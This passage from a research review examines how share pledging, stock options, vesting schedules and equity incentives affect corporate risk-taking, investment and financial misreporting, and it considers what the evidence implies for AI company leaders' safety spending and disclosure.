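In the same study, heavy pledging also went with more conservative business decisions. When a controlling shareholder had pledged more than three quarters of their stake, the company's spending on buildings and equipment was lower by 1.4% of its assets, and its research spending was lower by 0.13% of assets. The averages across all companies were 3.0% and 1.9% of assets. The company also sold products in about 10% more industries, which spreads its risks.

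These figures compare each company with itself at other times, so fixed differences between companies can't explain them. The pattern also held for both younger and older companies. Age could otherwise have explained it, since lenders prefer the shares of mature companies, which also tend to take fewer risks. But the risk-taking results don't use the 2011 law, because investment plans change too slowly to show the effect of a single shock. The evidence that pledging lowers a company's value is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes leaders cautious.

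Pledging can reduce risk-taking and still make crashes worse, because a leader can choose safer projects but can't control the market. Suppose a founder with no loan follows a plan that has a 10% chance of cutting the share price by 30%. A founder with a large pledge picks a safer plan with a 5% chance of the same fall, but if it happens, the lender sells the pledged stock and the total fall reaches 50%. The second company's share price is half as likely to fall, but its shareholders could lose half their money instead of 30%. A founder at an AI company who has pledged shares might likewise avoid a risky launch and still face a forced sale if all AI shares fell.

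### What lenders charge

In a paper published in December 2025, Shen and Zhang used the same law to study corporate borrowing. They compared companies whose insiders had to reduce large pledges with similar companies that the law affected less. The first group's interest costs fell, and it obtained larger and longer loans with fewer demands for collateral. Banks apparently regarded heavy pledging as a risk to the company and not only to the insider.

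Interest costs hardly changed with pledging until insiders together had pledged about 6% of the company's shares, and then rose sharply. For a chief executive or board chair alone, the threshold was about 2.5%. Shen and Zhang suggest boards use these figures to decide which pledges need approval.

Shen and Zhang found that pledging was associated with more corporate risk-taking and more earnings manipulation. They reason that a pledge works like an option, which conflicts with Dou and colleagues' explanation. The option explanation fits non-recourse loans best, but Dou and colleagues report that loans in Taiwan are typically recourse loans.

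The two studies may partly be describing different leaders. Dou and colleagues found caution among controlling shareholders, who could lose control of the company in a forced sale, but only a very weak effect elsewhere. Shen and Zhang found the largest effect on borrowing costs at companies without a controlling shareholder. That is slightly puzzling, because managers at such companies barely reduced their pledges after the law passed. However, Shen and Zhang looked at directors' pledges, and other directors may have cut theirs by more.

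Other research on debt is also divided. Puleo, McDonald and Kozlowski (2021), in *Share-pledging and the cost of debt*, found that investors accepted lower yields from companies whose executives had pledged shares, apparently because they expected those executives to be careful. Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Share Pledge and Corporate Debt Financing*, found that pledging by controlling shareholders was associated with more debt and higher borrowing costs, though these associations were weaker at companies with better governance and greater transparency. Lenders have good reason to study a company's risks, since they gain little from its successes. But they look for risks to repayment, and a product could harm many people without making its maker default.

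### Buying back shares to avoid a margin call

A controlling shareholder who fears a margin call can also use the company's money to support the share price. In a buyback, the company spends cash on its own shares, which tends to raise their price. If the increase keeps the shares above the margin threshold, an owner who has pledged them can benefit by much more than the increase in their value.

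Chan, Chen and colleagues tested this idea in *Share pledges and margin call pressure* (2018). An early version of the study, *Shares Pledged and Corporate Repurchase* (2013), found that Taiwanese companies with high pledging were more likely to buy back shares, especially after a large price drop. Chan and colleagues found no reliable link where the owner's control wasn't at stake, and buybacks became much less likely once regulation restricted voting rights on pledged shares. Investors seemed to understand the motive and responded less favorably to these buybacks than usual.

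Some of the buyback announcements may have been partly for show. Chen (2022), in *Insider ownership and share collateral with the incentive for share repurchases*, found that among companies whose insiders had pledged a high percentage of their shares, those with higher insider ownership announced more buybacks but completed less of each one, and their shares did worse afterwards. Companies can have innocent reasons for not finishing a buyback, such as a recovery in the share price, but the poor later performance makes a recovery a less likely explanation.

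The buyback finding is probably the most useful pledging result for judging safety investment, because it concerns how a company spends its cash. A leader could be careful about product launches and still approve a buyback that used up money meant for testing. But the studies didn't examine which budgets companies cut to pay for buybacks.

### Evidence from US companies

Pledging also seems to make crashes worse in the United States. Dou and colleagues cite a 2015 working paper by Ronald Anderson and Michael Puleo that linked pledging at US companies to a higher risk of extreme losses. Fabisik studied the market fall from May to October 2008 and found that returns were 2.9 percentage points lower for each 13.9-point increase in the fraction of shares a chief executive had pledged.

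In contrast to the cautious behaviour seen in Taiwan, Fabisik found no change in companies' research spending, capital spending or range of businesses during industry downturns, when margin calls are more likely. Pledging may not affect these decisions, or its effects on different executives may cancel out. Some executives invest the money they borrow elsewhere and so depend less on the company, while others spend it and have more to fear from a margin call.

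US investors also appear to distinguish between small and large pledges. In October 2012 Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, proposed to oppose all pledging. Shares of companies whose chief executives had pledged stock fell by 0.1% to 0.4% relative to others. A month later the firm limited its opposition to significant pledges. Companies whose chief executives had pledged more than 1% of all shares then gained 0.5% to 1.0% relative to companies without such pledges. Investors seemed to prefer a modest pledge to a ban, perhaps because an executive who borrows against shares keeps a stake they might otherwise sell. But these are small price movements around two announcements, and other news could account for some of them.

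### When a pledge helps the company

Several studies of mainland China are more favourable to pledging. Li, Liu and Scott (2019), in *Share pledges and firm value*, found that pledging was associated with higher company values among listed firms from 2003 to 2015. Lenders may prefer the shares of successful companies, so this doesn't establish that pledging raised company values.

How the borrower uses the money seems to matter. Pan and Qian's *Firm financing through insider stock pledges* (2024) reports that private companies in China often struggle to raise funds, and that some controlling shareholders pledge their own stock to help. These pledges rose from 7% of all pledges by controlling shareholders in 2003 to 36% in 2017. For each dollar borrowed this way, 87 cents reached the listed company. Share prices responded positively to these pledges but not to others. Over the whole period,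 about 70% of controlling shareholders' pledges financed other investments, probably including the shareholders' other businesses.

*The impact of share-pledging purposes on firm performance and innovation* (Jia, Jiang and Wang, 2024) compared 548 pledges that funded the company with 7,411 that funded the owner. Tobin's Q rose more after pledges that funded the company, and those companies received more patents over the next three years. The difference appeared only at companies not owned by the state, which find it harder to get bank loans. The study compared the two kinds of pledge with each other, so it can't show whether pledging to fund the company is better than not pledging. Owners may also be more willing to lend to companies that already have promising projects, which could explain some of the difference.

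Pan and Qian suggest that pledging looks harmful in Taiwan and the United States because companies there can raise money more easily than in China or because their controlling owners have smaller stakes. A founder who pledged stock to keep a young AI company running might resemble the Chinese cases, but one who borrowed to buy property or fund a different venture probably wouldn't. Even in China, a higher share price doesn't guarantee good conduct, since Zhang (2024) links pledging to misconduct in *Share pledging is linked to higher corporate misconduct in China, study finds*.

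### A US founder with a small loan

Suppose a US founder owns 10% of a $100 billion company and borrows $200 million against $500 million of stock. A lender using the usual Taiwanese terms would require collateral worth $240 million. The founder could meet margin calls by adding unpledged shares until the entire $10 billion stake had fallen to $240 million, a drop of almost 98%.

A Taiwanese insider who had pledged 88% of their stake, the average in the threatened group, would be far more exposed. If they had borrowed the maximum 60% against those shares, they would have no more shares to add as collateral once the share price had fallen by about 37%. Taiwanese prices fell by about 30% in the summer of 2008. The fear of losing control that may explain the Taiwanese results would hardly apply to the US founder.

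The founder in this example has pledged 0.5% of the company's shares, which is below both the 2.5% threshold in Shen and Zhang's study and the 1% level that worried US investors. The evidence so far does not suggest that such a loan would noticeably change the founder's decisions about risk or disclosure. The borrowing-cost result may also matter little to an AI company that raises money by selling shares, since it has no bank loans that could become more expensive.

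A founder with a larger stake is harder to judge. Someone who owns 40% of a company and pledges a quarter of that stake has pledged 10% of all the shares, well above both thresholds, but has plenty of unpledged stock to meet a margin call. The percentage of the company's shares that is pledged shows how much stock a lender might sell, and the percentage of the founder's stake gives some idea of how likely a forced sale is, but neither shows how much the founder has borrowed.

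A loan can also be riskier than it looks. A founder's wealth may consist mostly of AI shares that would all fall together, and other lenders may already have claims on them. If several insiders have pledged stock, a price fall that one of them could withstand might still trigger sales by the others. Shen and Zhang's 6% threshold covers all insiders together, perhaps for this reason, and is useful for detecting that risk. A board that checked only the founder's loan could miss it.

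## Natural experiments on option pay and vesting dates

Share pledges affect a minority of leaders, but most hired chief executives of large companies receive stock or options every year. Many studies have linked options to risk-taking. *Swinging for the fences*, for example, found that chief executives with many options invested more and had more extreme results, more often big losses than big gains.

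A correlation between option pay and company risk can't establish that the options caused the risk. A start-up with an uncertain product has a volatile share price however it pays its leader. Its board may also choose options because it wants a cautious manager to back risky projects, and people who enjoy risk may prefer jobs that pay in options.

Gormley and colleagues found direct evidence that risk affected pay (reverse causation). After companies learned that a chemical their workers had handled could cause cancer, boards cut the equity incentives in chief executives' new pay. The vega of a year's pay (its sensitivity to share price volatility) fell by about $7,600 relative to unaffected companies, and the delta (its sensitivity to the share price) fell by about $12,900. Because more risk led to fewer options here, reverse causation can hide a real effect of options on risk as well as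 create a false one.

Wang, Rajwani and Benischke (2026) studied US companies from 1992 to 2019, using court decisions about whether employees who know trade secrets can join a rival. They inferred chief executives' appetite for risk from how extraverted they were, and argue that boards adjust equity pay according to that appetite and past performance. If so, a simple comparison may also attribute to options effects that come from personality.

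### Option grants that rise on a schedule

Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, got around these problems by using boards' multi-year plans for granting options. Suppose a board gives its chief executive options worth $1 million a year for two years and then sets a new amount, which is usually higher. The increase in the third year happens because the old plan ended, and probably has little to do with the company's prospects that year. Other companies' plans end in different years, so those companies can serve as a comparison group. Some executives may have negotiated an early raise, so Shue and Townsend used the length of each previous plan to predict when the next one would end.

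The second test used boards that fix the number of options they grant instead of the value. In the paper's example, 28,128 options are worth $1 million when the share price is $100. If the price rises by 20%, the next 28,128 options are worth $1.2 million, while an executive on a fixed-value plan still gets $1 million. An industry-wide rise in share prices therefore increases the value of new grants under fixed-number plans but not under fixed-value plans.

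Both tests used data on the chief executives of about 1,500 large US companies from 1992 to 2010. In both, a 10% increase in new options raised share price volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%. At a company with the median volatility of 29%, that would raise volatility to about 30%. Nearly half of the increase came from extra borrowing, which makes shares more volatile even if the business stays the same. The estimated effect on investment was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

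Volatility didn't rise when a new plan was due but the options grant didn't increase, which suggests that the options, not the timing, explain the rise in other cases. Companies also announced no more new products than usual in those years. Gormley and colleagues object that the method assumes boards choose the type and length of plan without considering the consequences. That concern is fair, but the two tests rely on different assumptions and give very similar results. The results apply best to moderate increases of about 10% to 15%, and a very large grant might make a cautious executive take less risk.

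The borrowing result means that options could make an AI company's shares riskier without making any of its products more dangerous, although heavy debt can itself encourage gambles. Shue and Townsend found that the effect on volatility was about twice as large in technology and finance as elsewhere, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The 2005 accounting rule

Until 2005, most US companies could grant options at the current share price without reporting any cost. A new accounting rule, FAS 123R, required them to report the options' fair value as an expense. *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) found that options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points. The companies that faced the largest new expense cut options the most. Vega (how much executives' wealth changes with share-price volatility)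 fell significantly, but delta (how much it changes with the share price) changed little because companies gave executives more restricted stock and bonuses instead.

If options make leaders bolder, companies should have become more cautious after cutting them. Hayes and colleagues found little sign of this in investment, borrowing or overall risk. They concluded that favourable accounting had been an important reason companies used options, and that boards cared less about encouraging risk than theory suggests.

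The rule is an imperfect natural experiment. It applied to all listed US companies at about the same time, so no group was entirely unaffected. It was also expected. Gormley and colleagues point out that more than a hundred companies had started reporting the expense voluntarily by 2002. Some of the stock that replaced options vested only if the company reached a performance target, and Shue and Townsend note that this gives it an option-like payoff.

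Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang (2023), in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, studied the same rule and reached the opposite conclusion. They examined 1,327 companies from 1999 to 2011, excluding 2005, and compared those whose option expenses had been above the median before the rule with the rest. They estimated each company's risk from the share price volatility of the industries it operated in. This measure fell by 8.3 percentage points more at the companies that had relied on options, about a fifth of their earlier average of 41%. These companies opened safer lines of business and closed riskier ones, while their spending on research, equipment and acquisitions didn't change significantly. The new mix of businesses had poorer growth prospects, so the caution probably cost shareholders money.

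Managers may not have caused all of that fall. Companies that relied on options probably included many technology firms, and technology shares were unusually volatile around the dot-com crash of 2000. A measure based on industry volatility would fall as those industries became less volatile, even if a company kept the same businesses.

Oil and gas companies offer a narrower test, because they can reduce risk by hedging, for example by agreeing a selling price in advance. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* (Bakke, Mahmudi, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) found that companies that had paid their chief executives in options hedged much more after the rule, compared with similar companies that hadn't used options or had already been reporting the expense. This supports the view that options encourage risk-taking, at least for a decision that managers can change quickly.

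### Takeover protection in Delaware

Other researchers have studied how leaders with different pay respond to the same shock. In the mid-1990s, court decisions in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, gave those companies' managers more protection from hostile takeovers. A manager who is less worried about a takeover has less reason to pursue risky projects that would please shareholders.

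In *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation*, Low (2009) found that managers responded by reducing company risk by 6%, which lowered shareholders' wealth. Most of the reduction came from companies whose chief executive had a low vega. In a 2006 draft, Low put the reduction at 5% overall and more than 10% at low-vega companies. Companies later gave their managers stronger incentives to take risks, which is another example of companies changing pay in response to risk.

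Gormley and Matsa found similar caution in related work on anti-takeover laws. Kellogg Insight's *How Risk Aversion Motivates Executives* reports that managers protected by these laws made acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth on average, and that the managers who made most of these acquisitions tended to own larger stakes. Owning a larger stake seems to have made them more anxious to protect it.

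The Delaware decisions did not assign vega at random, so companies with low-vega leaders may have differed in other ways that made them more cautious. The result is also only partly relevant to founders with majority voting control. They are well protected from takeovers, but most hold shares, which have almost no vega, and many have far more at stake than a hired manager.

### When a chemical turns out to cause cancer

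Gormley and colleagues studied the situation closest to that of an AI company that discovers a serious hazard in a system it has already released. The US government's National Toxicology Program publishes a list of substances that cause cancer. When the program adds a chemical, companies whose workers have already handled that chemical suddenly face possible lawsuits and new regulation. Gormley and Matsa had earlier estimated a typical potential liability at about 5% of a company's assets.

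The study covered 143 affected companies and 341 unaffected ones in similar industries. It used additions to the list made in 1985, 1989, 1991, 2000 and 2004. The listings came as a surprise, so companies couldn't have chosen their leaders' existing options in response to them. The variance of affected companies' share prices (how widely they swing) rose by about 0.10 on average. The increase was about 50% larger where the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher, which is a fairly large difference between executives.

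High-vega leaders apparently did less to offset the new risk. They cut research less, built up less cash and were 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy a company in a different line of business. By contrast, leaders with a high delta, meaning more wealth tied to the share price, tended to cut debt further and save more cash. This fits the opposing effects of options that Stephen Ross described.

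Boards found it hard to change these incentives quickly. They cut the options and stock in new pay almost at once, but chief executives still held their old grants, so the delta of their total holdings didn't fall significantly until the fourth year, and the vega didn't until the sixth. A board that learned of a serious AI hazard would probably face the same delay if it relied on new grants to make its chief executive more careful.

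The results depend on the assumption that high-vega leaders didn't differ from others in some unmeasured way. Gormley and colleagues controlled for age, time in the job, company size, debt and several other factors, and the main findings held. But they couldn't directly measure a leader's taste for risk. They also knew only which industries used a chemical, so some of the "affected" companies may not have used it. Such errors would usually make the measured effects too small.

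The study didn't measure safety outcomes, such as whether companies improved ventilation, replaced the chemical or warned workers sooner. It counted research cuts as a way to reduce financial risk, although some of that research may have been a search for safer substitutes. Saving cash could have helped sick workers, since a company with more cash can pay larger claims. But Gormley and Matsa's earlier work found that shareholders tended to want companies to pay out more cash after a listing rather than save it.

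The comparison with AI is weakest on disclosure. A public agency announced the chemical hazards, so companies could not keep them secret. An AI company may be the first to learn that its system is dangerous, and its leader then has to decide whether to tell anyone.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies partly answer different questions. Shue and Townsend measured the total effect of granting more options, which raises both vega and delta. Low tried to isolate the effect of vega, which in theory encourages risk-taking, as did Gormley and colleagues. After the 2005 rule, companies replaced options with other kinds of pay, so studies of it can't easily show what would happen if a board removed options without replacing them.

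Old grants may also explain why Hayes and colleagues found so little change. In Carline and colleagues' data, companies that had relied on options cut the value of new option grants by 63% after the rule, but the vega of their chief executives' total holdings fell by only 17%. Shue and Townsend similarly found that new options had three to five times as much effect when they made up a large part of an executive's total options. A founder or long-serving chief executive with a huge existing stake may therefore hardly respond to a new grant.

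Share price volatility is an imperfect measure of managers' risk-taking because it reflects news about the economy and the industry as well as managers' decisions. It is also an input to the formula for vega, so volatility and vega can move together even if options have no effect on behaviour. Carline and colleagues' measure avoids that problem but would miss a risky decision within an existing business, such as launching an AI model early.

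Options may also encourage some risks more than others. Armstrong and Vashishtha (2012) found in *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value* that options might not lead managers to choose projects with company-specific risk if managers can instead take on market-wide risk, which they can hedge more easily in their own portfolios. An untested AI launch is mostly a company-specific risk, so evidence that options raise total volatility may overstate how much they encourage such a launch.

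On balance, the evidence suggests that options modestly increase financial risk. The study with the strongest design found an increase, and the studies of Delaware, carcinogens and oil hedging also suggest one. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. If Shue and Townsend's estimate applied to a 63% cut in new options, volatility would fall by roughly 27% to 41%, a drop that Hayes and colleagues would almost certainly have detected. Shue and Townsend also note that volatility among large companies was fairly stable during years when the use of options changed greatly.

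### What happens when shares vest

Vesting dates provide evidence about when leaders want the share price to be high. An executive whose stock vests this quarter can soon sell it, which creates the short-term pressure described in Stein's model.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, measured how much stock and how many options each US chief executive had due to vest in each quarter, using disclosures that began in 2006. Boards had mostly set the vesting dates several years earlier, so the dates were unlikely to reflect the company's current opportunities. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, executives sold $140,000 more equity in the same quarter, or 16% of the average amount sold. Growth in research and capital spending fell by an annualised 0.2% of total assets, or 11% of the average investment rate. An earlier version, *Equity Vesting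 and Managerial Myopia* (2013), found a similar link between research spending and equity vesting in the same year.

Short-sightedness seems the most likely explanation for the cuts, though the data cover only how much companies invested, not which projects they gave up. The cuts might have been good for shareholders if the companies had been spending too much. But a general drive for efficiency might also be expected to improve operating costs or sales growth, and Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found no improvement in either. Boards might instead have scheduled vesting for periods when they expected fewer good projects, but the results held for grants at least two years old, and few boards could predict a weak quarter that far ahead. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in these vesting quarters.

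*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2020) studies a sudden change in vesting dates. In a 2014 draft, Ladika and Sautner counted more than 700 companies that let executives' options vest early, before the 2005 accounting rule took effect, to avoid reporting an expense for them later. The rule applied to financial years starting after 15 June 2005, so a company whose year began in July had to comply about six months before one whose year began in January. That difference in timing had almost nothing to do with the companies' investment plans.

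Chief executives cut investment and reported higher short-term earnings after the options vested early. The timing makes this a strong test, although boards still chose whether to speed up vesting, and the event happened only once. The finding supports Edmans, Fang and Lewellen's result using a different source of variation. The evidence on vesting is therefore more consistent than the evidence on options and risk.

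Longer vesting periods are the obvious remedy, and some evidence supports them. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen cite a study by Flammer and Bansal, which found that shareholder proposals for longer-term executive pay improved companies' long-run performance. But *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) shows in a theoretical model that long vesting can backfire when a chief executive might lose the job before the options vest. An executive who would forfeit unvested options has a reason to produce good results quickly to stay employed. Long vesting should therefore work better for a leader whose job is secure, or who can keep the shares after leaving.

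### Applying the results to safety investment

The vesting studies are more relevant to AI safety investment than the studies of risk. Share price volatility is a poor measure of danger to the public. Research spending is also hard to interpret, since Gormley and colleagues treat a cut in it as caution, while Edmans, Fang and Lewellen treat a cut as a possible sign of short-sightedness.

Safety work is probably vulnerable to cuts when a leader's shares vest, because it costs money now and investors can't easily see its benefits. For a company with $10 billion of assets, the average effect that Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found would slow investment by about $20 million a year. If safety made up 5% of investment and every budget shrank by the same proportion, safety would lose $1 million. But a leader who wanted to keep a product on schedule might take the whole $20 million from safety. The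 study doesn't show which is more likely, because it didn't break down research spending by purpose.

The effect may also be smaller at leading AI companies. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen generally found a weaker link at larger companies, younger companies, and companies with more large outside shareholders, who have good reason to look beyond current earnings. Investors who value an AI company for its growth may not reward a small saving on research. Leaders of unlisted companies often can't sell shares when they vest, so a planned stock market listing or a company-organised share sale may create more pressure than the vesting date.

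Delays are even harder to study, because postponing a launch for another month of tests doesn't appear in the accounts as investment. Researchers could adapt the vesting method by comparing leaders' vesting dates with launch dates and the length of safety testing before each launch. They would need AI companies to publish this information in enough detail, and data on many launches, since a few rushed ones could easily coincide with vesting dates by chance.

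## Statistical studies of pay, pledging and misreporting

Most of the studies so far measured what leaders do with a company's money. Other researchers have tested whether leaders with more to gain from a high share price report their companies' results less honestly. Their findings conflict, sometimes for similar companies in the same years, and much of the disagreement comes from how they choose which companies to compare.

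### How researchers detect misreporting

Researchers can't observe dishonesty directly, so they look for signs of it in company accounts. Many use accruals, the part of reported profit that hasn't yet appeared as cash. *CEO incentives and earnings management* (Bergstresser and Philippon, 2006) explains accruals with the example of a company that buys a goose that lays golden eggs. The company pays for the goose at once but spreads the cost over the years it expects the goose to live. If managers assume a longer life, this year's cost falls and profit rises, but the company has no more cash. Managers also have to estimate how many customers who bought on credit will pay. Some go further and misclassify costs, as WorldCom did when it recorded operating expenses as investments.

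Researchers estimate a company's normal level of accruals from facts such as its sales growth and equipment, and call the rest discretionary. High discretionary accruals may only mean that the business is unusual, so they are weak evidence of dishonesty.

A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is better evidence that something was wrong, but many restatements fix innocent mistakes. In the data used for *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, companies later restated their results for 13% of company-years, but only 3% involved fraud or misreporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took enforcement action over the accounts in 2% of company-years. These tend to be the worst cases, since the SEC has limited staff. It can only pursue cases it finds, so a company with a clean record may have misreported without being caught.

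### Studies that found a link

Bergstresser and Philippon studied US companies from 1994 to 2000. They divided the amount a chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in the share price by that gain plus salary and bonus. An executive who would gain $250,000 and earns $750,000 in salary and bonus has a ratio of 25%, about the average. They compared this ratio with the size of the next year's accruals, whether those raised or lowered profit, because profit that managers move into one year has to come out of another.

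Among companies with less than $1 billion of assets, an increase in the ratio from 8% to 35% was associated with accruals that were larger by 2% of assets, compared with an average of about 9%. The estimate adjusts for company size, age, industry, growth prospects and several other factors. At larger companies, the same increase was associated with accruals that were larger by only about 0.4% of assets, compared with an average of 6%. When Bergstresser and Philippon calculated accruals from cash flow statements, the link at smaller companies was not statistically significant, although the estimate was no smaller.

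Chief executives also exercised more of their options in years of high accruals. When a company's accruals were among the highest 10% for the year, its chief executive exercised extra options worth about 0.022% of the company's market value, or $220,000 at a $1 billion company. While Xerox was inflating its results, its chief executive exercised more than $20 million of options, almost three times as much as in the previous five years. Xerox later cut its reported revenue for 1997 to 2001 by $2.1 billion. Executives exercise options for many reasons, so the timing alone doesn't show their intentions.

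Investors in those years seem to have trusted accruals too much, which would have made it worthwhile for executives to inflate them. Bergstresser and Philippon cite an estimate by Collins and Hribar that, between 1988 and 1997, betting against companies with overpriced accruals earned about 6% over two quarters. An executive who sold shares before the price corrected could have avoided the resulting loss.

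Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, used restatements to identify misreporting and found that it was more likely when the value of the chief executive's options was more sensitive to the share price. They found no such link for shares, restricted stock, long-term incentive payouts, or salary and bonus. One possible reason is that if the market discovers the deception and the share price collapses, shareholders lose heavily while option holders' losses are limited.

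*Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?* (Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, 2007) examines the wave of restatements that followed the late-1990s boom. Misstatements were much more likely when the chief executive held a very large amount of in-the-money options (those with an exercise price below the current share price). They were also more likely when the company was close to breaching a loan condition on its interest payments, was raising new debt or equity, or had a chief executive who also chaired the board. Efendi and colleagues see this as support for Jensen's theory that managers go to great lengths to defend an overvalued share price. An AI company that frequently raises money from investors meets at least one of these conditions.

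The last two results are hard to reconcile, because options that are deep in the money behave much like shares, and Burns and Kedia found no effect for shares. One difference is that a chief executive can often exercise such options and sell quickly, while founders and other long-term holders may keep their shares for years.

### How the choice of comparison changes the answer

Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006), in *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that the SEC accused of fraud between 1996 and 2003 with two groups that it hadn't accused. They measured equity incentives in several ways and found no consistent link with fraud.

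Large companies give their leaders more stock and also attract more lawsuits, so a simple comparison can suggest that stock incentives lead to lawsuits even when they don't. In the invented example below, large companies face a 5% chance of a shareholder lawsuit and small ones a 1% chance, regardless of how much stock their leaders own.

| Companies | Sued, leader has strong incentives | Sued, leader has weak incentives |
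|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Small | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| All | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |

The bottom row combines large and small companies, which makes strong incentives appear to more than double the risk of a lawsuit. This apparent effect disappears when companies of similar size are compared. Most researchers do adjust for size, but many other differences between companies could mislead them in the same way.

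Researchers usually pair each company that got into trouble with one that didn't but is of similar size and in the same industry. They then adjust for other differences with a formula, which typically assumes that a factor such as debt has the same effect at every company. If that assumption is wrong, they can attribute to incentives an effect that something else caused.

Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, instead paired companies whose chief executives had similar predicted incentives but different actual ones, much as a medical trial compares similar patients who got different doses. They predicted the strength of each executive's incentives from 19 facts, including the company's size and debt, the executive's time in the job and the make-up of the board. Their data covered about 4,000 US chief executives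 a year from 2001 to 2005, compared with about 1,500 in the database that most earlier researchers used.

The raw data showed the familiar pattern of more accounting trouble at companies with stronger incentives. Shareholders brought lawsuits over accounting at 132 companies in the fifth with the highest delta (sensitivity to the share price), and at 45 in the lowest fifth. There were 40 SEC actions in the highest fifth and 12 in the lowest. But across the 4,559 matched pairs, the companies with stronger incentives had accounting trouble no more often than their matches, and on some measures less often. Where the two companies were one fifth apart in incentives, 119 of those with stronger incentives had a restatement problem the following year, compared with 153 of those with weaker ones.

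The most striking difference was between chief executives in the top fifth and those in the next fifth down. The SEC took action in 9 cases in the first group and 29 in the second. Armstrong and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor, such as an executive's taste for risk, could undo this result only if it made one company in a pair more than six times as likely as the other to give strong incentives. For one of the restatement results, 1.37 times as likely would be enough. They made dozens of such comparisons, so a few large differences would probably turn up by chance.

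These findings may not apply to founders with very large stakes. In 72% of the pairs, the two chief executives were in adjacent fifths, and in just 5% they were three or more fifths apart, so the study provides little evidence on how a salaried manager with a few shares differs from a founder with billions of dollars in stock. Half of the chief executives in the top fifth had a delta below about $1.8 million, while a founder with a $1 billion stake has a delta of $10 million.

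Whether a study finds a link also depends partly on its method. Armstrong and colleagues reconstructed Erickson and colleagues' comparison with a similar but not identical set of companies. The standard statistical model again showed no link, but a model designed for matched groups showed that fraud cases were more common among chief executives with the strongest incentives. Pairing companies by incentives produced the same result for that group, although an unmeasured factor could fairly easily explain it.

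Small samples probably explain some of the conflicting results. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Erickson and colleagues had 50 company-years with fraud, Efendi and colleagues had 95 with restatements, and Burns and Kedia had 266. Armstrong and colleagues also reviewed ten earlier studies. Eight found some positive link between equity incentives and misreporting, but they disagreed about whether it came from options, shares or the whole portfolio. Monitoring may also hide an effect. If audit committees keep a closer watch on executives who have more to gain, strong incentives could increase the temptation to cheat without increasing the number of cases.

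### Whether volatility matters more than price

Armstrong and Larcker returned to the question with two other colleagues in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*. They treat misreporting as a gamble because it raises the share price for a while but risks a later crash. They cite an estimate that companies lose an average of 38% of their market value as a result of SEC enforcement. In their view, delta could therefore encourage or discourage misreporting by a cautious executive, while vega (sensitivity to volatility) should only encourage it.

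Suppose two executives each have an option on a $100 share. The first can buy at $20 and the second at $100. Overstating profits would raise the share price to $110, but if the SEC found out, the price would fall to $62. If the misreporting went undetected, either executive could make $10 more by exercising the option. If it were detected, the first would make $38 less. The second would have made nothing by exercising at $100, so would lose only the chance to profit from a later rise. The second therefore has more reason to misreport, even though the first has the higher delta.

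The study covered 20,445 company-years from 1992 to 2009 and averaged the incentives of each company's five highest-paid executives. When analyzed alone, a higher delta generally went with more misreporting. Once the researchers included vega, delta had almost no separate connection with misreporting, while vega still had a strong one. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, because executives with a high delta often have a high vega too, and delta can therefore appear to matter or not depending on which companies a researcher compares.

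Moving from the lowest tenth of vega to the highest raised the yearly chance of a fraud-related restatement by 3 percentage points and of SEC action by 2 points. These increases are as large as the average rates. Discretionary accruals rose by between 1.7% and 4.9% of assets, depending on how the researchers calculated them. Still, vega wouldn't help much in judging an individual company. If the restatement risk rises evenly from 1.5% in the lowest tenth to 4.5% in the highest, more than 95% of company-years in the highest tenth still have no fraud-related restatement.

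The result also held in matched pairs. Companies with high vega had fraud-related restatements in 3% of company-years, compared with 2% for similar companies with low vega, and SEC actions in 2%, compared with 1%. The 2010 study used the same broad method and found no positive effect of delta, so the two papers' results seem to differ because of what they measured and not just how they matched companies.

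Overconfident executives might both prefer options and bend the rules more often, which could explain part of the link. But misreporting also rose when the same chief executive's vega rose, so a fixed trait is less likely to be the whole explanation. Still, vega was not assigned at random. A board might grant more options just as the business becomes riskier and its profits harder to estimate, which would also make honest mistakes more common. The evidence is therefore weaker than that from the best natural experiments on option pay.

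Misreporting was also more common where executives had more valuable in-the-money options, which usually have little vega. This agrees with Efendi and colleagues' findings and suggests that having a large sum ready to cash in matters separately from vega. In years that companies later restated, their top executives made about twice as much from exercising options as top executives at other companies.

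Executives below the chief executive seem to matter as well. The chief executive's own figures added no predictive power beyond the average vega of the top five executives. At an AI company, the people who run the tests and write up the results may also hold options, so a board that looked only at the chief executive's pay could miss their incentives.

These results are mildly reassuring about founders whose wealth is mostly in ordinary shares, because such founders have almost no vega and the study found no separate link between ownership and misreporting. But the executives in the sample owned an average of 1.3% of their companies, so very few of them could have resembled a founder with a controlling stake.

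### The timing of good news

Leaders can mislead investors without publishing a false number, by releasing good news when they are about to sell shares and holding back bad news until afterwards. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2014) found that companies timed optional announcements for the months when their chief executives' stock was due to vest. The announcements brought favourable media coverage, temporarily raised the share price and made the shares easier to trade. The chief executives sold soon afterwards.

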